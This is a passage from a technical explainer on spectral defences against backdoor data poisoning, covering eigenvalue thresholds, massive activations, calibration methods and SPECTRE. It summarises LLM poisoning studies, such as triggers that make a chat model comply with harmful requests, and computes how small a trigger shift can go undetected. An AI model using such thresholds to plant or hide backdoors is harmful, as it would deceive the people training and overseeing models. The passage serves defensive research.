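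Baron's spike adds a random Gaussian amount to each example along one direction. A backdoor instead adds the whole shift to the poisoned examples and nothing to the clean ones. The threshold is the same because the derivation uses only the average squared amount added.

The formula is accurate at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, with σ² = 1 and extra variances of 2 and 3 along two directions. The formula predicts eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59. With 200 examples in 100 dimensions, it gave 3.55 and 4.66. Noise that took only the values −1 and 1 gave similar results.

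The top eigenvector also changes at the threshold. The squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector v and the true direction of the spike is

$$R^2 = \frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta}$$

above the threshold and zero below it. So a spike that is slightly too weak doesn't produce a slightly blurred eigenvector. In the limit of large n and d, the top eigenvector is at right angles to Δ and carries no information about the trigger. Even above the threshold, the angle shrinks to zero for a fixed spike only if γ does, a result of Johnstone and Lu that *A Guide for Sparse PCA* reviews.

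Solving θ > √γ for the number of examples gives

$$n > \frac{d}{\theta^2} = \frac{d\,\sigma^4}{\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^4}.$$

Suppose d is 4,096 and 2.4% of the examples are poisoned. A shift of length 10σ then needs about 720 examples, a shift of 5σ about 11,600, and a shift of 3σ about 89,000. Halving the shift multiplies the required number by 16, while halving a small poisoned fraction multiplies it by about 4.

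### Two definitions of the spike

Papers on this threshold define the size of a spike in two ways. Baron uses the extra variance along the direction, as above. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, and Baik and Silverstein, both use the total variance along it, including noise. If σ² = 1, the total is 1 + θ and the threshold becomes 1 + √γ. For γ = 0.8, the extra variance must exceed 0.89σ² and the total must exceed 1.89σ². A defender who required the extra variance to exceed 1.89σ² would overestimate the necessary shift by almost half.

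The definition of γ also varies between papers. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché define γ² as the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions, so their threshold is 1 + 1/γ.

### A worked example with 125 poisoned images

The truck-and-deer network described earlier has a layer with d = 4,096. Hayase and colleagues' weaker attack on it used 125 poisoned images with 5,000 clean ones, so n is 5,125, ε is 2.4% and γ is about 0.80. Under the simple null model, the upper edge of the bulk is at 3.59σ², and θ must exceed 0.894. The condition on the shift is

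$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 > \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{0.894}{0.0238}\,\sigma^2 \approx 37.6\,\sigma^2,$$

or a length of about 6.1σ. This is short compared with the noise. A clean activation vector typically lies √d σ = 64σ from the mean, because it has a little noise in each of 4,096 directions.

Lemma 3.1 of Tran and colleagues allows for the worst possible distribution and would require a shift of 15.7σ for the same data. A shift of that size guarantees that the scores separate the two groups, whereas at the spike threshold the top eigenvector only begins to contain some information about Δ.

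The table gives results for lengths between these two. Along v, the averages of the two groups are R‖Δ‖/σ within-group standard deviations apart. The values in the last column hold if the scores within each group follow a bell curve and the defender removes the 188 highest-scoring examples, about 1.5 times the number poisoned.

| Length of Δ | Largest eigenvalue | Angle between v and Δ | Gap between the groups, in standard deviations | Poisoned images left, of 125 |
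|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6σ | 3.59σ² (edge of the bulk) | 90° | 0 | about 120 |
| 6.5σ | 3.60σ² | 70° | 2.2 | about 66 |
| 7σ | 3.65σ² | 60° | 3.5 | about 21 |
| 8σ | 3.85σ² | 49° | 5.2 | fewer than 1 |
| 10σ | 4.51σ² | 37° | 8.0 | 0 |
| 15.7σ | 7.79σ² | 22° | 14.5 | 0 |

Increasing the shift from 6σ to 8σ takes the test from useless to nearly perfect. These predictions assume very large n and d, and the change would be somewhat more gradual in real data.

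Using fewer dimensions can lower the threshold. If the defender could project the activations onto 50 dimensions that contain all of Δ, γ would drop to about 0.01 and a shift of about 2.0σ would be enough. But the defender doesn't know Δ, so cannot easily choose those dimensions. A random projection onto 50 dimensions would be worse than none, because it would shorten the shift by a factor of about 9, and the original shift would then have to be about 18σ. The leading eigenvectors of the same data don't help either if the spike is below the threshold, because under this null model they point in random directions.

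### Testing the largest eigenvalue

A significance test on the largest eigenvalue can show whether a spike exists, which the spectral signature test cannot. It compares the eigenvalue with the range of values that noise alone would produce.

For clean data the largest eigenvalue is close to λ₊ but varies randomly around it. The variation follows the Tracy–Widom law, a lopsided distribution with a longer tail on the right. To apply it, the defender subtracts a centre μ from the largest eigenvalue and divides the result by a scale s. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, a paper on a statistical method for genetics, gives Johnstone's formulas for both. For data with σ² = 1 and at least as many examples as dimensions, they are

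$$\mu = \frac{(\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt{d})^2}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt{d}}{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Johnstone found the approximation good even for matrices as small as 20 by 5.

In the worked example, μ is 3.587 and s is 0.0082. Noise alone gives a rescaled eigenvalue above 0.98 5% of the time, so a defender testing at the 5% level would report a spike if the largest eigenvalue exceeded 3.595σ². A shift of 7σ has an expected eigenvalue of 3.65σ² and would usually exceed this cutoff. A shift of 6.5σ has an expected eigenvalue of 3.60σ² and might or might not exceed it. If the defender tests ten labels independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on clean data is 40%, so a stricter cutoff is sensible.

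The defender also has to estimate σ², and the test is very sensitive to errors in it. Overestimating σ² by 1% raises the cutoff by 0.036σ², more than four times the scale s. García-Medina (2026), in *Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition*, estimates σ² by dividing the median of the sample eigenvalues by the median of the Marchenko–Pastur law for σ² = 1. A few spikes would inflate the average but hardly affect the median. After finding a spike, the method removes its eigenvalue, re-estimates σ² from the rest and tests the next eigenvalue.

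García-Medina wanted to count the common factors behind stock returns. In simulations with factors near the threshold, tests based only on eigenvalues could give the wrong number, and the Tracy–Widom test needed much larger datasets to reach the right one. García-Medina therefore also required the eigenvector to be spread over many variables. This makes sense for a factor that affects the whole market, but it could make backdoors harder to detect, because the trigger in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks activated only a few groups of neurons.

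A significant result also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because ordinary differences between clean photographs can be enough to make the test reject the hypothesis of equal, independent noise.

### Detecting a spike and naming the poisoned examples

Identifying the poisoned examples is harder than detecting a spike. The eigenvalue combines evidence from the whole dataset, so many weak signals can add up to a clear result. But to identify poisoned examples, the defender has to judge each one by its own score, and more data cannot separate two overlapping groups by more than ‖Δ‖.

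Suppose that the shift is 3σ and the projection to 50 dimensions keeps all of it. The largest eigenvalue is then 1.27σ², which exceeds the noise centre of 1.21σ² by more than seven times the scale s. This is very strong evidence for a spike, but the two groups are only 2.6 standard deviations apart along the top eigenvector. Removing the 188 highest-scoring images would leave about 50 of the 125 poisoned ones. Even a defender who knew the exact direction of Δ would miss about 35.

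In the full 4,096 dimensions, the two tasks are closer together. Any shift large enough to create a visible spike is at least 6.1σ, so it would separate the groups almost perfectly if the defender knew its direction, but that direction is difficult to find.

Tests that use all the eigenvalues, instead of only the largest, can sometimes give evidence of a spike below the threshold. García-Medina cites work by Johnstone and Onatski on the power of such tests, but adds that this work doesn't provide a practical way to count factors. A later section discusses the limits that apply to every test.

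### A guarantee for finite datasets

Corollary A.2 of Tran and colleagues, the finite-sample version of Lemma 3.1, applies if fewer than a quarter of the examples are poisoned and no activation vector lies further from its group's mean than a fixed multiple of the typical distance. It then guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the sample's own top eigenvector separates the groups in the sense of the lemma, provided that

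$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{10\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad n \text{ is at least of order } \frac{d\log n}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the worked example, the first condition requires a shift of about 20σ. The second contains an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the defender would need about 2.5 million examples with the same poisoned fraction, roughly 500 times the number available.

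The proof requires this many examples because it relies on an accurate covariance estimate for each group. The poisoned group alone must have on the order of d log n examples, and 125 are far too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. The spike calculation doesn't require these estimates because it assumes that both groups have the same simple noise.

The sample requirement that Tran and colleagues call optimal is optimal only for the very general class of distributions they consider. Far fewer examples can be enough when the noise is well behaved, as in the worked example. Methods that estimate the clean covariance robustly have their own sample requirements, which a later section covers.

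### A fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset

So far the poisoned fraction has stayed constant as the dataset grew, and more data always helped. An attacker may instead be able to insert only a fixed number of examples, m, however much clean data the defender collects. When m is small compared with n, the added variance is about m‖Δ‖²/n, and the threshold condition becomes

$$m\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{dn}.$$

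The right-hand side grows with n, so adding clean data makes the test weaker. The extra data reduce the noise in the eigenvalues, but they shrink the spike faster. With 125 poisoned examples and d = 4,096, the shift needed for detection rises from 6.1σ with 5,000 clean examples to 12.7σ with 100,000 and 22.6σ with a million.

Testing a random subset of the dataset makes a backdoor harder to detect. A random half, for example, would contain about half of the poisoned examples, which halves the left-hand side of the condition but divides the right-hand side only by √2. To make detection easier, the defender has to divide the data so that the poisoned examples end up together, which is one advantage of testing each label separately. If the defender pooled all ten CIFAR-10 labels, the necessary shift would be 10.7σ instead of 6.1σ, even if every label had the same average activation.

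Fixed counts matter in practice because a small, nearly constant number of documents can poison large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for compute-efficient training. To separate the effect of model size from that of data quantity, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount.

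Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

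The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

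Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on attack success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

For a covariance test, however, the amount of clean data matters a great deal. Suppose that an average document has 1,000 tokens and that the defender computes one vector of 4,096 activations for each document. With 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned activations would have to shift by about 30σ to stand out in the smallest model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens. In the largest model's 260 billion tokens, they would have to shift by about 64σ, which is the typical distance of a clean activation vector from the mean. The defender therefore needs a shift more than twice as large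 in the larger dataset, although the attack is about equally hard in both. The defender also cannot divide pretraining documents into classes, because they have no class labels.

These particular documents might still be easy to find, because hundreds of random tokens probably produce unusual activations with or without a backdoor. The experiments also cover only a few simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training into a chat model. A harder behaviour may need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

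Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, told to answer everything in German, had written these lists in reply to a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

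They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. Without them, nothing in the training data would teach the model to connect the German influence with the name instead of with the task of writing numbers. They also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary, however many clean ones they added.

This complicates the prediction that dilution hides a backdoor, because the calculation above keeps Δ fixed while n grows. If adding clean data also strengthens the network's response to the trigger, Δ may become longer. To offset the dilution, its length would have to grow at least as fast as the fourth root of n.

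## What if clean activations do not look like simple noise?

The calculations in the previous section treat clean activation vectors as independent draws from a single group, with equal variance in every direction and few extreme values. Clean activations in real networks violate all of these assumptions. The violations cause false alarms when they push clean eigenvalues above the edge of the bulk, and missed backdoors when ordinary variation exceeds the variance a trigger adds.

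### Unequal variance across directions

Suppose 90% of the directions have a variance of 0.5 and the other 10% have a variance of 5.5. The average is 1, so a defender who assumed equal variance would put the upper edge of the bulk at 3.59 for the 4,096 dimensions and 5,125 images of the earlier example. But about 410 directions have a true variance of 5.5, so hundreds of clean eigenvalues would lie above that edge and look like spikes.

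The generalised Marchenko–Pastur equation gives the correct edge. Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, present it in a form equivalent to the following. Write $\tau_j$ for the clean variance along direction j, and define

$$\lambda(s) = s\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\tau_j}{s-\tau_j}\right).$$

The upper edge is the minimum of λ(s) over all s larger than every $\tau_j$. A spike whose total variance s is larger than the point where λ reaches that minimum produces a sample eigenvalue at λ(s). If every $\tau_j$ equals σ² and s is σ²(1+θ), λ(s) reduces to the formula for the largest eigenvalue in the previous section.

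In the example, the minimum is at s = 7.06 and the edge is at 9.44. With 2.4% of the images poisoned, a shift along one of the low-variance directions would need a length of 16.6 to produce an eigenvalue above this edge. If the defender could test the low-variance directions on their own, a length of 4.2 would be enough. Whitening, covered in the next section, can recover some of this lost sensitivity.

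Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the eigenvalues of feed-forward activations with a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with α typically between 1.1 and 1.3 for LLaMA models. With α = 1.2 and 4,096 dimensions, the largest clean variance is about 880 times the average, and almost 100 directions have a true variance above the equal-variance edge. To produce more variance than the largest clean direction, the 125 poisoned images would have to shift by about three times the typical distance of a clean vector from the mean.

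Word frequencies are one cause of this pattern. A few words are very common and most are rare, and *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law in the covariance of a model's input embeddings from these frequencies. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that the exponent rose with layer depth and fell during training, often to below 1. A null model fitted to one layer or checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another.

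### Heavy tails

The Tracy–Widom law describes the largest eigenvalue only if extreme values are sufficiently rare. Ding and Yang found the exact condition for data built from independent entries. If x is an entry rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the law holds if and only if

$$s^4\,P(|x|\ge s)\to 0 \quad\text{as } s\to\infty.$$

This condition is slightly weaker than requiring a finite fourth moment. If it fails, a single huge entry can push the largest eigenvalue above any fixed level, and the probability of this does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

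No finite dataset can confirm a condition about infinitely large values, so it is more useful to ask how extreme one example must be to cause a false alarm. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and equal variance, one clean activation vector of length 93σ is enough to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk, and that is less than 1.5 times the typical length of 64σ. If the vector is much longer than 93σ, the defender can recognise the problem because one example scores far higher than all the others.

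The assumption that a vector's entries are independent is also unrealistic, since neurons in the same layer respond to related things. *Tracy-Widom law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic form concentration* (Chen and Lyu, 2026) proves the Tracy-Widom law without this assumption. The entries of a vector q may depend on each other if different vectors are independent and quantities of the form $q^\top A q$ stay close to their averages. When A is the identity matrix, this quantity is the squared length of q, so all activation vectors must have nearly the same length. In many transformers, the networks behind current language models, the lengths vary far too much to meet this requirement.

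### A few very large values in transformers

In many language models, a few activation dimensions take very large values on certain tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these "massive activations" to a single dimension in the input to one feed-forward network. When that dimension's value passes a threshold, the network's output becomes massive. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

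Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the top eigenvector in ten language models and found that it was between 70% and 99.9% in middle layers. They then recomputed the covariance without the first token of each passage or any special tokens, such as the marker some models add at the start. The table gives their results for about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of up to 128 tokens.

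| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

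None of these spectra is close to the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so with this many tokens the upper edge for equal, independent noise is about 1.6 times the average variance. The measured top eigenvalue is about 740 times the average, and dropping the first token reduces it to 30 times. For Llama-3.1-8B without the first token, the edge is 2.7 times the average variance and the top eigenvalue is 117 times.

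The top eigenvector's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it was 92.4% at layer 6, 45.4% at layer 10 and 6.0% after the final normalisation. In untrained versions of the network, it was about 4%. That is still 30 times the average variance, so the simple null model fails even before training.

In a covariance test, massive activations look very much like a backdoor. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan found 99.7% of the variance along the top eigenvector. Removing the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length reduced this share to 2.9%. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that the massive vectors in Qwen3-4B have nearly the same direction whatever the input. So a small fraction of clean tokens shifts a long way in one direction, which is the pattern expected of poisoned examples. The spectral signature test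 would rank these tokens highest and could easily miss a trigger that causes a smaller shift.

Vision transformers can have the same problem. In DINOv2, the top eigenvector accounted for 96.2% of the variance after layer 8. In a version with registers, which are extra tokens the network can use for intermediate results, it accounted for only 4.0%.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that the Marchenko–Pastur law is a good null model for language models because normalising activations at every block leaves them centred and only weakly correlated. But this normalisation rescales the numbers within one token's vector. It does not give each dimension the same variance across tokens or remove correlations between dimensions. Pythia-160M's top eigenvalue is still about 46 times the average after the final normalisation.

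*EigenTrack* detects made-up answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94. It uses a classifier trained on labelled examples, so the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law can be a useful input even though the law does not describe normal activations. A defender without labelled backdoors cannot rely on such a classifier. Ettori and colleagues also apply the spike threshold for total variance to the extra variance, which is the confusion described in the previous section.

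### Tokens from the same text

A passage of 100 tokens gives 100 activation vectors, but they share a subject, an author and a style. Treating them as independent makes the sample look larger than it is.

Suppose a defender has 100 documents of 100 tokens each and a layer with 768 dimensions. If the 10,000 vectors were independent noise with a variance of 1, the upper edge would be at 1.63. Now suppose that, in each dimension, any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.1. The generalised equation, with the roles of examples and dimensions exchanged, puts the edge at 2.50. About 2,300 independent vectors would give the same edge, so the effective sample for this test is less than a quarter of its apparent size. A defender who used 1.63 as the edge would see many false spikes.

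In *Edge universality of separable covariance matrices* (2018), the edge's position likewise depends on both the covariance between dimensions and the covariance between examples. *Local Law and Outlier Eigenvalues of Spiked Separable Covariance Matrices* (2026) shows that either covariance can also produce isolated eigenvalues. A web page that repeats one sentence hundreds of times could therefore cause a spike, even if the sentence is unremarkable on its own.

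The defender can avoid dependence within documents by computing one vector per document. This reduces n, and averaging over a long document would dilute a trigger that affects only a few tokens.

### Natural subgroups

Clean data often contain several groups, such as photographs of deer in snow and in forest. For k groups with shares $p_g$, means $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_g$, the overall covariance splits into a within-group part and a between-group part:

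$$\Sigma = \sum_{g=1}^{k} p_g\,\Sigma_g + \sum_{g=1}^{k} p_g\,(\mu_g-\mu)(\mu_g-\mu)^\top.$$

The mixture identity for poisoned data is the case k = 2. The between-group part of the covariance has at most k − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because the deviations $\mu_g-\mu$, weighted by the shares, sum to zero. So k well-separated clean groups can produce k − 1 outlying eigenvalues without a backdoor, or k if the defender does not subtract the overall mean.

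Two equal clean subgroups a distance ‖Δ‖ apart add a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × ‖Δ‖² = 0.25‖Δ‖². A poisoned group that makes up 2.4% of the images and lies the same distance from the clean ones adds 0.024‖Δ‖², about a tenth as much. It would have to be 3.2 times as far away to add as much variance as the two subgroups. Under the simple null model with 5,125 images, two clean halves need to be only 1.9σ apart to push an eigenvalue out of the bulk, compared with 6.1σ for the poisoned images.

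Natural subgroups can also reverse the ranking of individual examples. If the top eigenvector separates the clean examples into two equal groups, the overall mean lies midway between them. Poisoned images near that midpoint would get the lowest scores.

Image classifiers show this group structure clearly. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) attributes the spectrum's main features to particular parts of the data by removing each part and checking which feature disappears. With C classes, the differences between class averages cause C − 1 outlying eigenvalues, the variation within classes causes the bulk, and the overall mean causes one even larger eigenvalue unless it is subtracted. The class averages move further out of the bulk with depth. This is a problem for the defender, because the spectral signature test also works best in late layers.

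According to *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data* (2015), once the groups differ by more than a critical amount, isolated eigenvalues appear and their eigenvectors show which examples belong together. But the eigenvectors don't identify the cause of the difference, which could be an attacker, a camera or the weather.

Outlying eigenvectors often carry information that a network needs for its ordinary tasks. In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), Ettori compressed BERT, an older language model, by keeping only the activation eigenvectors above a fitted Marchenko–Pastur edge and then retraining. The number of parameters fell by 81%, while average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%. However, the number of eigenvectors above the edge depended partly on which quantile of the eigenvalues Ettori chose to set the noise variance.

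*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found related evidence in the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama. Weight directions whose singular values fell outside the Marchenko–Pastur range overlapped strongly with eigenvectors of the activation covariance. In Pythia, this overlap was absent at the start of training and appeared within the first 1,000 updates.

### Ways to calibrate the null model

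A defender can replace the simple null model with one that keeps more of the structure of clean data. The main options differ in which parts of that structure they keep.

| Method | What it keeps | What it removes or ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Centring each class | Variation within classes | Differences between class averages |
| Generalised Marchenko–Pastur equation | Unequal variances | Heavy tails and dependence between examples |
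| Column permutation | The values within each dimension | Correlations between dimensions and between examples |
| Bootstrap over documents | All structure within each document | Dependence between documents |
| Matched clean models | Structure from the architecture, ordinary training and inputs | The backdoor, if the match is good |

The defender can centre each class by subtracting its label's average activation vector, or by testing each label separately, as Tran and colleagues do. With ten classes, this removes up to nine benign spikes. A backdoor's signature remains when poisoned examples share a label with clean ones. Differences between subgroups within a label also remain, so they can still cause false alarms. If the defender finds these subgroups by clustering and centres them too, the poisoned examples may form their own cluster, and subtracting its average would erase the signature.

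The generalised Marchenko–Pastur equation requires the true clean variances. If the defender estimates them from the data under test, a backdoor's extra variance becomes part of the null model and raises the predicted edge. The Tracy–Widom result of Ding and Yang also doesn't apply when one clean variance is far from the rest. Massive activations can produce such a variance, so a defender would have to remove them first or treat them as a known spike.

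Column permutation, often called parallel analysis, shuffles each dimension's values across examples, independently of the other dimensions. The defender repeats this many times and compares the largest eigenvalue of the real data with those of the shuffled data. Shuffling keeps each dimension's variance and extreme values but removes every correlation, including those from clean subgroups and from tokens of the same text. A significant result may therefore mean only that neurons in a normal network are correlated.

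Permutation can also hide a backdoor. In the equal-variance example, a shift of 7σ gives a largest eigenvalue of 3.65σ². If the shift is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, shuffling removes its effect, and the largest eigenvalue returns to about 3.59σ². But if the whole shift is in one neuron, shuffling leaves that neuron's variance unchanged at 2.17σ². The shuffled data then have the same largest eigenvalue as the real data, and the test would miss the backdoor. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks showed that this is a realistic concern.

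A bootstrap over documents repeatedly draws whole documents at random, with replacement, and recomputes the eigenvalues each time. This preserves the dependence between tokens in the same document. Delisle and Tan resampled whole articles to check one of their results for GPT-2. The bootstrap shows how stable an eigenvalue is, but on suspect data it does not provide a null model, because the resamples also contain the poisoned documents. The bootstrap can expose a spike caused by one strange document, because the spike should vanish in the roughly 37% of resamples that omit that document. Resampling from a trusted clean collection gives a null model, though repeated documents can inflate the largest eigenvalue when documents are scarce.

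A baseline built from matched clean models preserves the most structure of clean activations. The defender runs the same inputs through several known clean models of the same design and compares their eigenvalues with the suspect model's. Massive activations and natural subgroups should then appear in both the clean and suspect models. The processing must match closely, because adding a start marker raised the top eigenvector's share in Gemma-2-2B from 8.8% to 76.5%. In Pythia-160M, that share fell from 87.6% with 128-token passages to 33.0% with 2,049-token contexts.

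This method also needs many reference models. A clean suspect model that is otherwise comparable to k reference models has a 1/(k+1) chance of having the largest eigenvalue among them. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 clean reference models, which is practical for small networks but rarely for large language models. When the method is used to screen training data, comparing against a clean reference may also remove part of the evidence, because a poisoned image of a truck labelled "deer" probably stands out among deer even in a network that has never learned the trigger.

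Even with a well-calibrated null model, an outlying eigenvalue shows only that some examples or models differ from the reference in a consistent way. A batch of photographs from a new camera could add as much variance along one direction as a trigger does. The covariance matrix cannot distinguish the two cases because it contains no information about who added the images or how the network behaves on them.

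## Does estimating the clean covariance robustly expose weaker backdoors?

Robustly estimating the clean covariance does expose weaker backdoors in most published tests. The spectral signature test finds the direction in which all the activations vary most, so it can miss a trigger that shifts them in a direction where clean activations vary little. SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues) estimates the covariance of the clean examples alone and rescales the activations so that such a shift stands out. With 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, it removed nearly all of the poison in several attacks where the spectral signature test found none. But SPECTRE fails for some combinations of labels and triggers, and the defender must estimate how many examples are poisoned.

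### Shifts along a low-variance direction

Suppose that clean activations have a variance of 100 in a wide direction and 1 in a perpendicular, narrow direction. An attacker adds 125 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, and the trigger shifts their activations by 10 along the narrow direction. The variance there rises from 1 to 3.4, still far below 100. The top eigenvector therefore still points along the wide direction, where poisoned and clean images look alike, and the test discards mostly clean images. Yet the two groups are ten standard deviations apart along the narrow direction, so a defender who looked there could separate them almost perfectly.

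Whitening solves this problem by multiplying the centred activations by $\Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}$, which gives the clean data a variance of 1 in every direction. A whitened vector's length is its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in units of the clean data's spread. In the example, whitening reduces the variance in the wide direction to 1 and leaves 3.4 in the narrow one, so the top eigenvector now points along the shift.

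Whitening with the covariance of all the examples would not have this effect, because it would divide the 3.4 by itself and leave a variance of 1 in both directions. The defender has to estimate the covariance of the clean examples without knowing which ones are clean.

### The steps of SPECTRE

1. Train the network on the whole training set, collect the activation vectors for one label and subtract their mean.
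2. Project the vectors onto the k leading eigenvectors of their covariance.
3. Estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples with a robust estimator.
4. Whiten each projected vector $h_i$ to get $\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$.
5. Give each example a quantum entropy score.
6. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. Here εn is the number of poisoned examples.

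The score in step 5 is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the average of $\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top$ over all the examples and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is its largest eigenvalue. The formula is easier to read in terms of eigenvectors. The score is a weighted average of the squared projections of $\tilde h_i$ onto the eigenvectors of $\tilde\Sigma$, and an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has a weight proportional to $\exp(\alpha(\lambda-1)/(\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1))$.

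If α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by k. As α goes to infinity, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the spectral signature test. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top eigenvector about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. If k is 50 and only one eigenvalue differs from 1, the top eigenvector gets about 53% of the weight and each other direction gets about 1%.

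The score comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They wanted to catch outliers that lie in several directions at once, which a single eigenvector would miss. They look for a matrix U that assigns weights to directions, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the U that maximises

$$\alpha\operatorname{Tr}(U\Sigma) + S(U), \qquad S(U) = -\operatorname{Tr}(U\log U).$$

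The first term favours directions of high variance. The second, known in physics as quantum entropy, favours spreading the weight across many directions. The solution is proportional to $\exp(\alpha\Sigma)$. Dong and colleagues divided Σ by its largest eigenvalue and found that α = 4 was a good rule of thumb on synthetic data, word embeddings and images with dead pixels.

Hayase and colleagues subtract 1 from the eigenvalues before scaling them, which matters when the signature is weak. With a top eigenvalue of 1.2, the earlier scaling would give the top direction only about twice the weight of an ordinary one. A larger difference is that Dong and colleagues whitened their real data with the covariance of a separate clean dataset, which SPECTRE does not require.

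Hayase and colleagues compared several values of α on three attacks, which used one, two or three different trigger pixels. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal.

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

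The 500 poisoned images vary a lot in many directions even after whitening, which pulls the top eigenvector 36 degrees away from the true shift. The squared length works well for these images because it includes all those directions. The 62 poisoned images stand out in only one direction, so the squared length dilutes the signal with noise from the other directions.

### How an estimator resists a corrupted minority

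Poisoned examples need not look unusual individually. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that outliers blend in if they are no further from the mean than a typical clean vector. If the outliers lie in random directions, their effects on the average mostly cancel. To move the average far, many of them must lie in a similar direction from the mean, which increases the variance in that direction.

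Suppose that a fraction ε of the examples moves the average by δ in some direction. Those examples must lie δ/ε away on average, so they add at least

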